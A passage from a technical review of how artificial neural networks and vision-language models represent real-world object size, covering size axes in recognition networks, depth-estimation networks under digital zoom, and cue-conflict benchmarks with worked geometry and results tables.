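An untrained network had no size axis, and scrambling the test images' pixels removed the effect. Changing the objects' image extent did not alter the representation. In the network trained on repainted images, whose textures were no longer tied to particular objects, the size axis followed silhouettes better than textures. Similarly, in an fMRI experiment with ten people, silhouettes of big and small objects produced different activity in size-sensitive cortex, but textures did not.

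So the axis depends on what an object looks like, mostly its shape, which rules out image extent. The result is little evidence that size is computed from distance, because an object on a blank background has almost no cue to distance except its identity. Familiar size explains the result much better, as does a cruder cue, such as a tendency for big things to be boxy. The axis also did not reliably separate big animals from small ones, which is odd for a general measure of physical size. Huang and colleagues say that the bottom-up factors they studied are unlikely to separate toy cars from real ones.

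Huang and colleagues like artificial networks partly because experimenters can switch units on and off. The intervention in this study removed PC2, a direction across all 256 channels of the layer, rather than a single unit. AlexNet's accuracy at naming objects in photographs then fell from 52.6% to 48.5%, so the later layers evidently use that direction. But PC2 carries more variance than any direction except PC1, so removing it would probably reduce accuracy whatever it represented. Only a shift in some output about size would show that the network uses PC2 as information about size.

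### Why equal image extents are not enough

Many earlier experiments on object size showed every object at the same image extent, so that extent could not explain the results. Lu and Golomb (2025), in *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines*, point out that this confounds size with distance, and they include the stimuli of Huang and colleagues in the criticism. For a given camera, equal extents make distance proportional to size, so a basketball three times as wide as an apple is also three times as far away. No statistical correction can then distinguish a layer that encodes size from one that encodes distance.

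Lu and Golomb addressed this by letting image extent vary. They used 200 photographs, each showing a different kind of object in a natural setting, for which an open dataset already had EEG recordings from ten people. They fed the same photographs to ResNet, a network trained to classify images, and CLIP, which is trained to match images with text. They chose one early and one late layer from each network and calculated the partial rank correlation of each layer's matrix with object size, image extent and depth, controlling for the other two each time.

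The early layers of both networks correlated with image extent and depth. The late layers correlated most strongly with object size, and more weakly with extent in ResNet and depth in CLIP. When Lu and Golomb cut the objects out of their backgrounds, all the correlations shrank. The early layers still correlated with extent and the late layers with object size, but the correlation with depth disappeared except for a small effect in ResNet's late layer. EEG responses followed a similar order, matching depth most closely about 87 ms after the picture appeared, extent at 138 ms and object size at 206 ms.

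The significance tests behind these results are lenient. To estimate chance correlations, Lu and Golomb shuffled the 19,900 cells of each network's matrix as if they were independent, but each image contributes to 199 of them. Chance correlations under that shuffle have a standard deviation of about 0.007, so a correlation of 0.014 counts as significant. A stricter test shuffles the images and rebuilds the matrix. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain revealed by magnetoencephalography* used this stricter test with 48 pictures of places and still found that networks represented the size of the pictured space, more strongly in high layers than in low ones.

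### What a depth computed from size and extent can separate

According to their Methods, Lu and Golomb calculated depth by dividing each object's size rating by its extent in pixels, rather than measuring it in the photographs. Depth can still add something once size and extent are controlled for, because a dissimilarity matrix holds absolute differences, and taking absolute values breaks the exact dependence of depth on size and extent. In a regression on logarithms, that dependence would hold and depth would add nothing.

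To see what survives, suppose first that depth really is proportional to S/h. For any pair of objects,

|Δ ln D| = |Δ ln S − Δ ln h|

The 1 m table spans 100 pixels at 10 m. A 4 m car spans 200 pixels at 20 m and 50 pixels at 80 m. Whether the table is paired with the near car or the far car, the size entry is two doublings and the extent entry is one. The depth entry is one doubling for the near car and three for the far car. Given the size and extent matrices, then, the depth matrix adds only whether the physically larger object in each pair is also the larger one in the image.

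A layer whose matrix reflects that information may or may not contain a depth feature. For example, nine objects could combine three sizes with three extents, where each size and extent is double the one before. A layer could represent only their log size and log extent, along perpendicular directions. If dissimilarity is the straight-line distance in that layer, its partial correlation with depth, controlling for size and extent, is 0.35. This happens because neither the layer's distances nor the depth entries are simple weighted sums of the size and extent entries, and both depart from such sums in similar ways. If the matrices used squared differences instead, the layer's matrix would be exactly the sum of the size and extent matrices, with nothing left over to correlate with depth.

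The real depth index is further from distance than this, because the size ratings aren't in metres. *THINGSplus* (Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart, 2023) collected them on a scale anchored with nine objects, from a grain of sand to an aircraft carrier, spaced roughly evenly in the logarithm of size. The average ratings run from 100 for a grain of sand to 423 for a subway. If the grain is half a millimetre across and a subway carriage is 20 m long, the carriage would have to be 40,000 times as far away to have the same image extent, but its index would be only 4.2 times as high. Halving an object's image extent doubles the index, and so does raising its rating from 200 to 400, which represents a roughly 700-fold increase in physical size.

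The index also depends on where the rating scale starts. An object rated 200 that spans 200 pixels and one rated 300 that spans 300 pixels get the same depth. Adding 100 to every rating leaves the size matrix unchanged, but the two depths become 1.5 and 1.33.

This matters most for the claim about object size. Lu and Golomb overstate their result when they say they eliminated the confounding influence of depth. Photographers tend to fill the frame with their subject, so in photographs of single objects, extent varies far less than physical size. If sizes typically vary by a factor of 10 around their average and extents by a factor of 1.5, independently and with a fixed focal length, log size and log distance correlate at 0.98. Controlling for an index that responds mainly to extent removes little of this correlation. A late layer that encoded only distance from the camera could therefore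 still appear to encode object size.

In the reviews published with eLife's *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines*, one reviewer objected that the paper did not validate its depth measure. Lu and Golomb replied that the measure was a proxy based on perspective geometry, and said they would describe the size representation as "partially disentangled". Collecting ratings of apparent distance for the 200 photographs would be an easy improvement.

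The early-layer depth result is harder to attribute to arithmetic alone, because it disappeared when the backgrounds were removed, even though the size ratings and pixel counts stayed the same. Something in the backgrounds must have contributed to it, perhaps blur or the texture of the ground. It remains unclear whether this gave the network information about distance.

### Object size from words alone

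Word2Vec is a language model that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in news text. Lu and Golomb gave it the names of the 200 objects and ran the same analysis. Its partial correlation was 0.19 with object size, −0.006 with image extent and −0.004 with depth. We should expect the last two values to be near zero, because Word2Vec has no access to images and so can't distinguish a close-up of a ferry from a distant view.

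The object-size result relies on a size matrix built from ratings of nouns, not photographs. Stoinski and colleagues' raters read a word such as "boat" and marked on the scale how big such a thing usually is, and each noun's rating averages about 45 of these judgements. A photograph of a toy boat would therefore get the same value as a photograph of a real one. Lu and Golomb's "real-world size" is familiar size by construction, and a layer could match it perfectly just by recognising the object.

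The result may not even require a layer to recognize particular objects. The set has one photograph per kind of object, so size varies with broader categories. Buildings are big and tools are small, so a layer that separated the two for any reason would correlate with size. After a reviewer raised this concern, Lu and Golomb showed that object size explained some variance in the EEG that Word2Vec similarity did not. This only partly answers the concern, because Word2Vec is a rough measure of what people know about objects. Knowledge that it misses, including much knowledge of familiar size, would still be credited to object size.

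The weaker size effect without backgrounds doesn't settle the question either. Backgrounds supply the distance cues a network would need for distance-scaled size, but they also make objects easier to recognise, so removing them should weaken the correlation on either account.

Lu and Golomb's own interpretation is similar. They describe object size as a higher-level dimension that draws on semantic knowledge. The distinction between knowing an object's size and seeing that size may not matter much to a person who wants to recognise a ferry, but it is essential for a network that has to report whether the object in front of the camera is a ferry or a bath toy.

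### Toys, scaled copies and unfamiliar shapes

Scale models are a natural test because they keep an object's shape but change its size. In *SizeNet*, Li and Dong (2021) took or collected pictures of real police cars, fire trucks and bullet trains, and of scale models of each. In the test images, the vehicle filled the frame. They trained five recognition networks to name the six classes. When the pictures showed only real vehicles or only scale models, the networks were right at least 95% of the time. When the set included both, accuracy fell to between 71% and 75%. AlexNet mistook 31 of 100 real police cars for scale models and 23 of 100 scale models for real police cars.

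A network that always recognised the vehicle but guessed between real and model would have scored 50%, so these networks did find some cue. The cue could as easily have been the sheen of plastic or a tabletop in the background as an estimate of size. Li and Dong's own system reached 98%, but only because they worked out the shooting distance of every test picture by hand and supplied it. The dataset is small and home-made, and the experiment measures labels rather than internal features. Still, the result fits the expectation that recognition networks handle size mainly through category.

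Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, make a similar mistake. *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports that they often rely on the usual sizes of things when shown toy miniatures or architectural models, and may say that a door is taller than a truck even in a rendering that shrinks the truck. The paper describes common errors but does not count how often familiar size overrode visible evidence.

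Scaled copies of a single part seem to give the opposite result. The dataset in *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) includes O-rings, slotted pins and steel balls, each in several sizes that otherwise look nearly identical. A detector trained on synthetic images told the sizes apart even when each part appeared alone, and the paper concludes that it recovers absolute scale. But the camera stayed within a restricted range of distances in both training and testing, and at a nearly constant distance, image extent is enough to tell the sizes apart. Doubling the camera distance would show whether the detector then classifies a large ring as a small one.

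Unfamiliar shapes would make the cleanest test, but each shape would have to appear at several sizes, because even an unrecognisable shape can evidently suggest a large or small object. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which pictures that kept their coarse form but were too distorted to recognise still activated size-sensitive regions of the human brain.

An experimenter could therefore render, say, ten invented shapes, each at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 m, on a textured floor at distances from 5 to 40 m. Shape would then be unrelated to size, and the rendering program would supply the true distances, so the experimenter would not need to compute them from ratings. The set should include many pairs in which the physically larger object has the smaller image, because those pairs separate the depth matrix from the other two. A layer that represents familiar size would respond the same way to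 all four versions of a shape, apart from differences due to image extent and position. If dissimilarity still grew with physical size at a constant image extent, familiarity could not be the reason. As with single features, the experimenter would also have to rule out a response to distance alone or to relative extent.

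## Depth-estimating networks: whether apparent size sets the distance they report

A depth-estimating network takes a single photograph and outputs a distance for every pixel. This makes it a natural place to look for distance-scaled size, because an experimenter can read the inferred distance without a probe. But that distance is evidence about an object's size only if the network infers it from something other than the object's image extent, which depth researchers usually call apparent size.

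### Distance from extent and distance from position

Suppose a network recognises a car, assumes the usual height L of 1.5 m, and solves the pinhole relation for distance:

d = f × L / h

Converting the extent back into a size with this distance gives h × d / f = L, the height the network assumed at the start. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall at 15 m spans 100 pixels, and so does a model car 0.3 m tall at 3 m. The network would output 15 m for both, so a size feature that used this distance would have a full-sized car's value in both cases. The feature would track familiar size, even though it combines extent with distance.

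An object's position in the picture gives a distance without this circularity. Solving the earlier horizon relation for distance, with the camera E metres up and the object's foot v pixels below the horizon, gives

d = f × E / v

With the camera 1.6 m above the ground, the bottom of the real car is 107 pixels below the horizon and the bottom of the model car is 533. The formula gives distances of 15 m and 3 m, and the extents then give the correct heights of 1.5 m and 0.3 m. The network needs the right camera height and an object that stands on the ground, but no information about cars. The resulting size is E × h / v, the camera height times the horizon ratio, so distance-scaled extent and relative extent are the same in such a network.

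A network may also mix the two cues. If inferred distance varies as h^(−e) when only the image extent h changes, inferred size varies as h^(1−e). Halving an object's outline then halves its inferred size if e is 0, reduces it by 29% if e is 0.5, and has no effect if e is 1. An experimenter can measure e by resizing an object in the picture and leaving the rest unchanged.

### Cars pasted into road scenes

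This is essentially what van Dijk and de Croon did in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (2019). They cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI, a collection of road images from a car-mounted camera, and pasted them into free spaces in other KITTI images at simulated distances of one to three times the original. At twice the distance, a car should have half the extent, and its bottom should be half as far below the horizon. They changed both extent and position in one set of images, only position in a second, and only extent in a third. They then averaged the network's depth estimates over a flat area on the front or back of the car.

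The experiment tested four networks: MonoDepth, SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner. When both position and extent changed, all of them tracked the distance well except LKVOLearner, which overestimated it. When only position changed, all four still roughly tracked the distance. When only extent changed, none of their distance estimates changed, so e was close to 0.

That last result is geometrically correct. On a flat road, a car that takes up half its usual extent in the image, with its wheels in the same place, is a half-sized car at the same distance. A size feature that used these distances would have given the correct size for a model car.

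MonoDepth didn't need familiar objects to estimate distance either. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted triangles into images, the network output distances that seemed to follow the triangles' lowest points. It failed to detect a fridge and a dog, and output the depth of flat road in their place, until the researchers added a dark shadow underneath. The network apparently used the shadow to find where an object meets the ground.

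The weakness of this cue is that it depends on the camera. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated changes in camera pitch by cropping the images at different heights, which moved the horizon by up to 30 pixels. In the first version of their paper, which covers only MonoDepth, the horizon implied by the network's depth map moved only 0.71 times as far. The estimated distances to obstacles also changed, although cropping doesn't change how far each object is below the horizon. The networks therefore relied partly on height in the frame, so a bump in the road that tilts the camera could change the inferred size of every car in view.

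Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2023), in *GenDepth*, ran a related test in a driving simulator. They trained a network with one fixed camera, then changed the camera's properties one at a time. The most informative change was lowering the camera from 1.5 m to 1.2 m, which hardly affects the extent of objects in the image but moves their bases closer to the horizon. A network that still assumed a height of 1.5 m would overestimate every distance by 25%. The network did become less accurate for the ground and for objects standing on it. Stretching the view horizontally, which widens objects but keeps their vertical positions the same, did not reduce accuracy. Koledić and colleagues conclude that most of the errors arose because the relation between position and distance had changed, though some inconsistencies suggest that the network also used other cues.

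Position was a reliable cue for these networks because a camera fixed to one vehicle always has the same height and nearly the same pitch. It is less reliable in photographs from many cameras. The blog article *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeats the pasted-car experiment on DPT, a newer network trained on varied images before its final training on KITTI. DPT relied less than MonoDepth on where the car touched the ground, and the car's scale contributed to its accuracy, but changing the scale alone still did not make the inferred distance increase properly. DPT also has a different architecture, so the experiment can't show whether the varied training images caused the difference.

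Networks can be designed to use either cue. In *GVDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024) trained one version of a network to get distance from object size and another to get it from vertical position. When trained on Waymo, a driving dataset with unusually high cameras, the object-size version had an average relative error of 18% on KITTI, and the position version had 8%. When trained on DDAD, another driving dataset, the object-size version did better, with an error of 12% compared with 22%. *Excavating the Potential Capacity of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021) treats heavy dependence on vertical position as overfitting, and joins parts of training images together to vary where things appear.

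There is also some direct evidence that depth networks can use image extent. Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues (2023) tested networks on relative size, using a test based on experiments with people, in *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation*. The networks were right about 77% of the time on average. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) reports that vision-language models can mistake either cue for depth order.

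### Metres require a focal length

Both distance formulas contain the focal length f, so a network that outputs distances in metres has to know or assume something about the camera. *Metric3D v2* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two photographs taken from different distances by cameras with different focal lengths. The photographs look as though one camera took them both from about the same place.

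Networks handle the camera's focal length in three ways. Some predict distance in metres directly from the pixels without using it, which amounts to assuming a typical camera for each kind of scene. Some estimate it from the picture. Others, including Metric3D, require the user to supply it. In one version of Metric3D's method, training rescales the true distances as if every picture came from a standard camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The network then outputs distances for that camera, and a final step multiplies them by f / 1,000, where f is the actual camera's focal length in pixels.

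### The digital-zoom test

Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, test whether these approaches work by using digital zoom, which means cropping a photograph and enlarging the crop to the original size. If the photograph is W pixels wide and the crop is w pixels wide, the zoom factor is s = W / w. The result has exactly the geometry of a photograph from the same spot with a longer focal length:

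f′ = s × f

The principal point, where the camera's axis meets the picture, moves from c to

c′ = s × (c − x0 + ½) − ½

where x0 is the left edge of the crop and the halves appear because coordinates refer to the centres of pixels. The same formulas apply vertically. They require no assumption about the scene. Nothing in it has moved, so every point that remains in the picture should keep its distance, and a network's focal-length estimate should grow by a factor of s. The experimenter doesn't need to know any true distances, because the test compares the network's output only with its own output for the original picture.

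Noor and Arifin summarise each network with two exponents:

zoomed distance / original distance ≈ s^(−α)

zoomed focal estimate / original focal estimate ≈ s^β

A correct network has α = 0 and β = 1. If α is 1, doubling the zoom halves the inferred distance, as if the camera had moved closer.

Now consider a network that computes distance from extent, using an assumed object size L and its own focal estimate f̂. It starts from d = f̂ × L / h. The zoom multiplies h by s and f̂ by s^β, so it multiplies d by s^(β−1), which gives

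α = 1 − β, or α + β = 1

At f = 1,000, the 1 m object at 10 m spans 100 pixels, and a 2× zoom doubles that to 200. If the focal estimate stays at 1,000, the network puts the object at 5 m. If β is 0.65, the focal estimate rises to 1,569 and the estimated distance is 7.8 m. Only a focal estimate of 2,000 gives the correct 10 m.

The sum α + β also determines how the zoom changes inferred widths. A point's sideways position is X = (u − c) × d / f̂, where u is its horizontal pixel coordinate, so the zoom multiplies X by s^(1−α−β). When α + β = 1, every object keeps its inferred width and height even though its distance is wrong.

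This error is tempting because the zoomed photograph has another valid interpretation. A point at sideways position X and depth Z appears at

u = s × f × X / Z + c = f × X / (Z / s) + c

The left side describes the real scene through a camera with focal length s × f. The right side describes the scene squashed towards the camera by a factor of s, seen through the original camera. The two pictures are identical pixel for pixel. Squashing keeps a car's width and height the same, but at s = 2 a 4.5 m car seen from behind becomes only 2.25 m long. A network could detect that the car is too short, or that the corners of a building are no longer square. Object widths and heights give no such clue, and neither does a flat wall facing the camera, which stays flat when squashed.

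### Results with 800 photographs

Noor and Arifin used 200 photographs each from KITTI, the indoor collection NYUv2, and the indoor and outdoor parts of DIODE, a laser-scanned collection. They zoomed each photograph by 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 times. They tested Depth Anything 3 Nested on only 200 of the photographs. The last column of the table gives α after they supplied the true focal length or field of view of the zoomed photograph.

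| Network | Source of focal length | α | β | α with true camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 Small | none | 0.95 | – | – |
| ZoeDepth | none | 0.61 | – | – |
| Depth Pro | network's estimate | 0.31 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| MoGe-2 Small | network's estimate | 0.36 | 0.56 | −0.08 |
| UniDepthV2 Small | network's estimate | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Depth Anything 3 Nested | network's estimate | 0.56 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
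| Metric3D v2 Small | user | – | – | −0.07 |

A 3× zoom shrinks Depth Anything V2 Small's distance estimates to about 35% of their original values (α = 0.95). On the pixels that stay in view, its average relative error nearly doubles, from 0.34 to 0.65. The large version does only somewhat better (α = 0.73).

The networks that estimate the camera handle small zooms better than large ones. For Depth Pro, α is 0.10 up to 1.5× and 0.32 from 2×, because the focal estimate falls further behind as the zoom increases. Noor and Arifin explain this lag statistically. Suppose that log focal lengths in the training images have mean μ and variance τ², and that a picture gives an estimate x of its own log focal length with error variance σ². The guess with the smallest average squared error is then

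μ + ρ(x − μ), with ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Zooming adds log s to x but only ρ log s to the guess, so β = ρ. On this account, Depth Pro's β of 0.65 means the error variance is a little over half the variance of focal lengths in training. Dividing each estimate's deviation from the mean by β undoes the shrinkage and lowers Depth Pro's α to 0.04, but it also amplifies errors in the estimate. With the correction, Depth Anything 3 Nested, which has a lower β, became consistent under zoom but less accurate.

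Depth Pro's error comes entirely from its estimate of the focal length, f̂. The network computes distance as f̂ × C, where C is computed from the pixels without f̂. When the network is given the true focal length, α falls to −0.03, so C must shrink almost exactly as 1/s. The sum α + β is therefore close to 1 because of how Depth Pro computes distance, and it isn't separate evidence that the network uses extent. Depth Anything 3 Nested has the same structure.

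Metric3D is similar internally. With the correct focal length, its α is −0.07, so zoom appears to have little effect on the distance it reports. When Noor and Arifin instead supplied the focal length of the original picture, as could happen if someone crops a photograph without updating its metadata, α rose to 0.93. The network's final step, multiplying by the focal length f, accounts for the whole difference of 1. Before that step, its output shrinks with zoom almost as much as that of Depth Anything V2 Small. A low α is therefore very weak evidence about which cues a network uses when its user supplies the focal length.

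Using the true focal length didn't always make distances more accurate. On unzoomed pictures, it raised the typical error in overall scale from a factor of 1.15 to 1.21 for Depth Pro and from 1.10 to 1.36 for Depth Anything 3 Nested, but lowered it for MoGe-2 and UniDepthV2. The first two networks seem to have learned focal estimates that compensate for errors elsewhere. An experimenter who converts their distances into sizes has to choose between the true focal length and the network's estimate, and the choice can noticeably change the sizes.

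Language-model agents wrote and ran the experiment code with limited direction, according to Noor and Arifin, who say they checked the code and results themselves. The test would be easy to repeat independently, since it needs only a crop and a resize.

### Blur, real lenses and separated causes

Digital zoom also blurs pictures. To check whether blur caused the effect, Noor and Arifin reduced pictures to half size and enlarged them again, which loses as much detail as a 2× zoom but keeps the same view. This changed the reported distances by 1.3% for Depth Anything V2 Small and by at most 4.1% for any of the main networks.

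They also photographed 50 static scenes using a tripod-mounted camera with a real zoom lens. Depth Anything V2 Small had an α of 0.76 with both the lens and digital zoom on the same scenes. Depth Pro had an α of −0.08 with both, so it handled these scenes correctly although it had failed on KITTI and NYUv2. MoGe-2 and UniDepthV2 did worse with the real lens than with digital zoom. Blur clearly doesn't explain the main result.

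A zoom also removes the surroundings of whatever it enlarges. Noor and Arifin separated the two effects by pasting the 2× crop onto a plain canvas at its original size and place, which removed only the surroundings. This multiplied the distances estimated by Depth Anything V2 Small by 0.96. Enlarging the pasted crop to fill the frame then multiplied them by 0.58. When they instead shrank the whole picture to half size on a plain canvas, the distances grew by a factor of 1.76. ZoeDepth followed the same pattern, with factors of 0.95, 0.66 and 1.47. With UniDepthV2, however, removing the surroundings multiplied the distances by 0.75, and enlargement made little difference. Ordinary photographs contain nothing like a plain canvas, so the canvas itself may have caused some of these changes.

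Noor and Arifin tried to correct Depth Anything V2 by training it to output the same distances before and after a zoom. Its α on KITTI fell from 1.03 to 0.18, but blurring a picture without zooming now changed its distances by 30%. The network had learned to treat blur as a sign of zoom, so anyone who reports a low α should also report the blur control. Noor and Arifin then started again from the original network and also trained it to keep its distances unchanged when a picture was only blurred. This version had an α of 0.05 and a blur effect of 5%, but its average error on unzoomed KITTI pictures rose from the original network's 0.138 to 0.175.

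### The familiar-object check

Noor and Arifin also found no sign that networks use the usual sizes of familiar objects to set the scale. They divided 429 pictures into familiar objects, such as people, cars and chairs, and surfaces, such as walls, floors and roads. They reasoned that if familiar objects set the scale, distances to objects would change less under zoom than distances to surfaces. Distances to objects changed more instead, though the difference was tiny. For Depth Anything V2 Small, α was 1.07 on objects and 1.01 on surfaces, and for Depth Pro it was 0.38 and 0.36.

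That prediction seems to be backwards. A network that uses familiar size computes d = f̂ × L / h with a fixed L, and by Noor and Arifin's own derivation its α is 1 − β, or 1 if it ignores the camera. Familiar size therefore makes distances follow the zoom fully instead of protecting against it, because the car in the squashed scene has its normal width and height. An α of 1.07 on familiar objects is compatible with heavy use of familiar size, but the check can't show that the networks use it, since surfaces gave almost the same result.

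### A zoom also changes position below the horizon

Van Dijk and de Croon found networks that estimate distance without using apparent size, while Noor and Arifin conclude that Depth Anything V2 estimates it mainly from apparent size. Different networks and training images could explain the disagreement, or the findings may be compatible, because zooming an image changes an object's vertical position as well as its apparent size.

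Take a network that uses only position, so that d = f̂ × E / v. A zoom centred on the horizon leaves the horizon in place and moves a foot that was v pixels below it to s × v pixels below it. The focal estimate grows by s^β, so the distance changes by

s^β / s = s^(β−1)

and again α = 1 − β. In the example with the camera 1.6 m up, the foot of the 1 m object at 10 m is 160 pixels below the horizon. After a 2× zoom, it is 320 pixels below, and a network that still assumes f = 1,000 gets 1,000 × 1.6 / 320 = 5 m. Extent gave 5 m too. The zoom doesn't even have to be centred on the horizon, provided that the network locates the horizon in the new picture, because enlargement multiplies every separation within the picture by s.

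The next table gives the factor by which a network's distance estimate should change if it assumes a fixed focal length and uses only one of the cues. The first four rows are Noor and Arifin's manipulations, and the last two are van Dijk and de Croon's.

| Change to the picture | Extent only | Position only | Depth Anything V2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× digital zoom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Crop pasted at its original size and place | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
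| Pasted crop enlarged 2× | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Whole picture shrunk to half | 2 | 2 | 1.76 |
| One car shrunk to half, foot in place | 2 | 1 | no data |
| One car's foot raised halfway to the horizon, extent unchanged | 1 | 2 | no data |

None of the first four rows distinguishes the cues. The blur control changes neither cue, and a real zoom lens changes both. The paper's supplement doesn't contain a test that distinguishes them either.

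Noor and Arifin's results do count against a cruder use of position, in which a network always treats the horizon as halfway up the frame. They zoomed some KITTI and NYUv2 pictures about the centres of their four quarters, and α was of the same order as for central zooms. A network that relied entirely on height in the frame would have given very different results for these crops. In a picture 400 pixels high, for example, a 2× zoom into a lower quarter moves an object's foot from 150 to 100 pixels below the middle row, so the inferred distance would rise by half when it should appear to fall. A network that worked out the horizon from, say, converging road edges would have given similar results for both kinds of zoom.

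The squashed-scene argument adds to the ambiguity. A network that assumed a fixed camera and recovered the squashed scene perfectly would have an α of 1, whether it used extent, position, floor texture or all of them. An α near 1 is therefore good evidence that the network's assumed camera doesn't follow the zoom, but weak evidence about which cue it uses. A lower α in a network without a focal estimate doesn't prove that the network partly detects the zoom, either. If its inferred distances grow only as D^g, the squashed scene gives α = g, so ZoeDepth's 0.61 could reflect compressed distances. On KITTI, Depth Anything V2 Small has an α of 1.28, which neither cue predicts on its own.

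Image extent is a more plausible explanation indoors than on the road. *GenDepth* (Koledić et al.) describes object size as the cue that networks rely on heavily indoors, and position as a cue specific to vehicles with a fixed camera. Depth Anything V2 Small has an α of 1.07 on the indoor NYUv2 pictures. For road scenes, the zoom results do not settle which explanation is correct.

The pasted-car experiment could settle it. For a network whose distance varies as f̂ × h^(−e) × v^(−p), a zoom gives

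α = e + p − β

with β = 0 if the network has no focal estimate. The zoom test measures only the sum of e and p, whereas resizing a car with its foot in place measures e alone. Van Dijk and de Croon's results put MonoDepth at an e of about 0 and a p of about 1, so it should have an α near 1 in a zoom centred on the horizon, despite ignoring extent. Depth Anything V2 could have the same values or the reverse. If its e is near 1, its distances only repeat the sizes it assumed, and they can't show that one of its size features measures anything. If its e is near 0, they would give the correct size for a model car on the road.

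## Scenes in which the picture misleads about size

A vision-language model answers in words, so an experimenter can ask it about an object's size directly instead of first calculating the size from a distance map. Ordinary photographs make a poor test because the taller object usually has the taller silhouette, so a model that only compares silhouettes will give nearly the same answers as one that works out physical heights. Scenes with cue conflict, such as those where the narrower object has the wider silhouette, can distinguish the two. Asked which object is wider, a model that follows image extent will pick the wrong one, while a model that corrects for distance will pick the right one.

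### Shapes with no usual size

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) creates such conflicts in computer-rendered scenes. Each scene contains four to eight differently coloured cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a plain grey floor. Their sizes vary randomly from 0.3 to 2 scene units regardless of shape, so a model can't rely on familiar size. The model receives a picture and a statement, such as "the red cube is taller than the blue cone", and has to answer true or false. The prompt instructs the model to judge real sizes, distances and positions in the scene, not in the 2D picture.

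The statements use five relations. For each one, Dan names a cue that a model could read straight off the picture:

| Relation | True in the scene if | Picture cue |
|---|---|---|
| closer | A's centre is nearer the camera than B's | A covers more pixels |
| taller | A is physically taller than B | A's silhouette is taller |
| fits | the gap between B and C is at least as wide as A | the pixel gap is at least as wide as A's silhouette |
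| touching | the surfaces are less than 0.02 units apart | the silhouettes are within 3 pixels of each other |
| between | C lies within 10 degrees of the line from A to B, seen from either end | the silhouettes' centres pass a similar test, with 20 degrees |

Dan discarded borderline cases. In "taller" statements, one object is at least 25% taller than the other. In "fits" statements, the gap is either at least 1.2 times the object's width or at most 0.8 times.

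When objects are placed at random in scenes of medium difficulty, the cues for every relation except "closer" are right 82 to 99% of the time. Dan therefore adjusted the scene generator until the cue was right for exactly half of the true statements and half of the false ones. A model that only followed the cues would then score 50%. Each relation has 120 statements at each of three difficulty levels, or 600 statements per level across all relations.

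The main measure is the shortcut gap:

shortcut gap = accuracy when the cue is right − accuracy when the cue is wrong

On the medium level, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged 96% of statements correctly when the cue was correct and 61% when it was misleading, a gap of 35 percentage points. There are equally many statements of each kind, so a gap of g points means that the answers agree with the cue (50 + g/2)% of the time, which is 67.5% here. A perfect model and a model that guesses both have a gap of 0, so the gap is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

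### A 132-pixel cube and a 60-pixel gap

In one scene, a pink cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap between a purple cylinder and an orange sphere is 60 pixels wide, so the cube looks far too wide to pass through. On the floor, however, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so it would fit. Given only the picture, GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube would not fit. When Dan added an overhead scale map of the scene, all three answered that it would.

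The gap is farther from the camera than the cube, but distance probably isn't the whole explanation. For a gap facing the camera, the pinhole relation would require

(1.85 / 60) / (1.12 / 132) = 3.6

The gap would have to be 3.6 times as far away as the cube, which is a large ratio for a camera that stands 8 to 14 units from the middle of the scene. The gap also runs at a slant to the line of sight, so foreshortening narrows it in the picture.

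Suppose the gap is 1.5 times as far away as the cube. A model that scaled both pixel widths by distance would estimate the gap's width as 60 × 1.5 × 1.12 / 132 = 0.76 units and still output that the cube doesn't fit. To get this statement right, a model has to recover the gap's direction as well as its distance, so a wrong answer about "fits" is not always a failure of size constancy.

### Results by relation

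Dan ran the three models at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much text a model generates before it answers. The table gives accuracy over all relations and the shortcut gap for each relation, on the medium level:

| Model | Accuracy | closer | taller | fits | touching | between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 0 | 3 | 32 | 27 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 0 | 17 | 65 | 50 | 43 |
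| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82% | 0 | 17 | 45 | 18 | 43 |

The 95% interval for a single relation is about 15 points either way. Dan also tested several weaker models, but five of them scored below 70% even when given the exact position of every object, so we can't infer much from their errors about how they process pictures.

"Taller" is the most direct question about object size. Opus 5.5 has almost no gap on it at any level (−3 to 5 points), so its judgements of height evidently don't follow silhouettes. GPT-5.5's gap falls from 33 points on the easy level to 17 on the middle level and 13 on the hard level, and Gemini's falls from 23 to 17 to 8.

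The gap is smallest in the hard scenes, perhaps because the horizon is almost always visible in them. The camera looks down at only 8 to 20 degrees in these scenes, compared with 45 to 60 degrees in the easy scenes, where the horizon is never visible. A program that used the horizon ratio solved 88% of the misleading "taller" statements on the hard level and 23% on the easy one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini may therefore be using relative extent, but this is a guess, because the levels also differ in clutter, shadows and occlusion, and the intervals are wide.

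The gap for "fits" is much larger. GPT-5.5 got 33% of the misleading "fits" statements right, which is worse than chance. Gemini got 50% and Opus 5.5 got 68%.

"Closer" served as a control. In these scenes, the nearer object always stands lower in the picture, so a model can answer correctly from position alone. A gap of 0 means only that the models don't treat the larger silhouette as the nearer one.

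### How a gap can arise without a shortcut

An observer who ignores silhouettes can still have a shortcut gap if the misleading statements are harder. Suppose the observer estimates the ratio of gap width to object width without bias, but with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm. This observer is right 99% of the time when the gap is twice as wide as the object, and 77% of the time when it is 1.25 times as wide. If a test used the first kind of item wherever the cue was right and the second wherever it was wrong, the observer would have a shortcut gap of 22 points.

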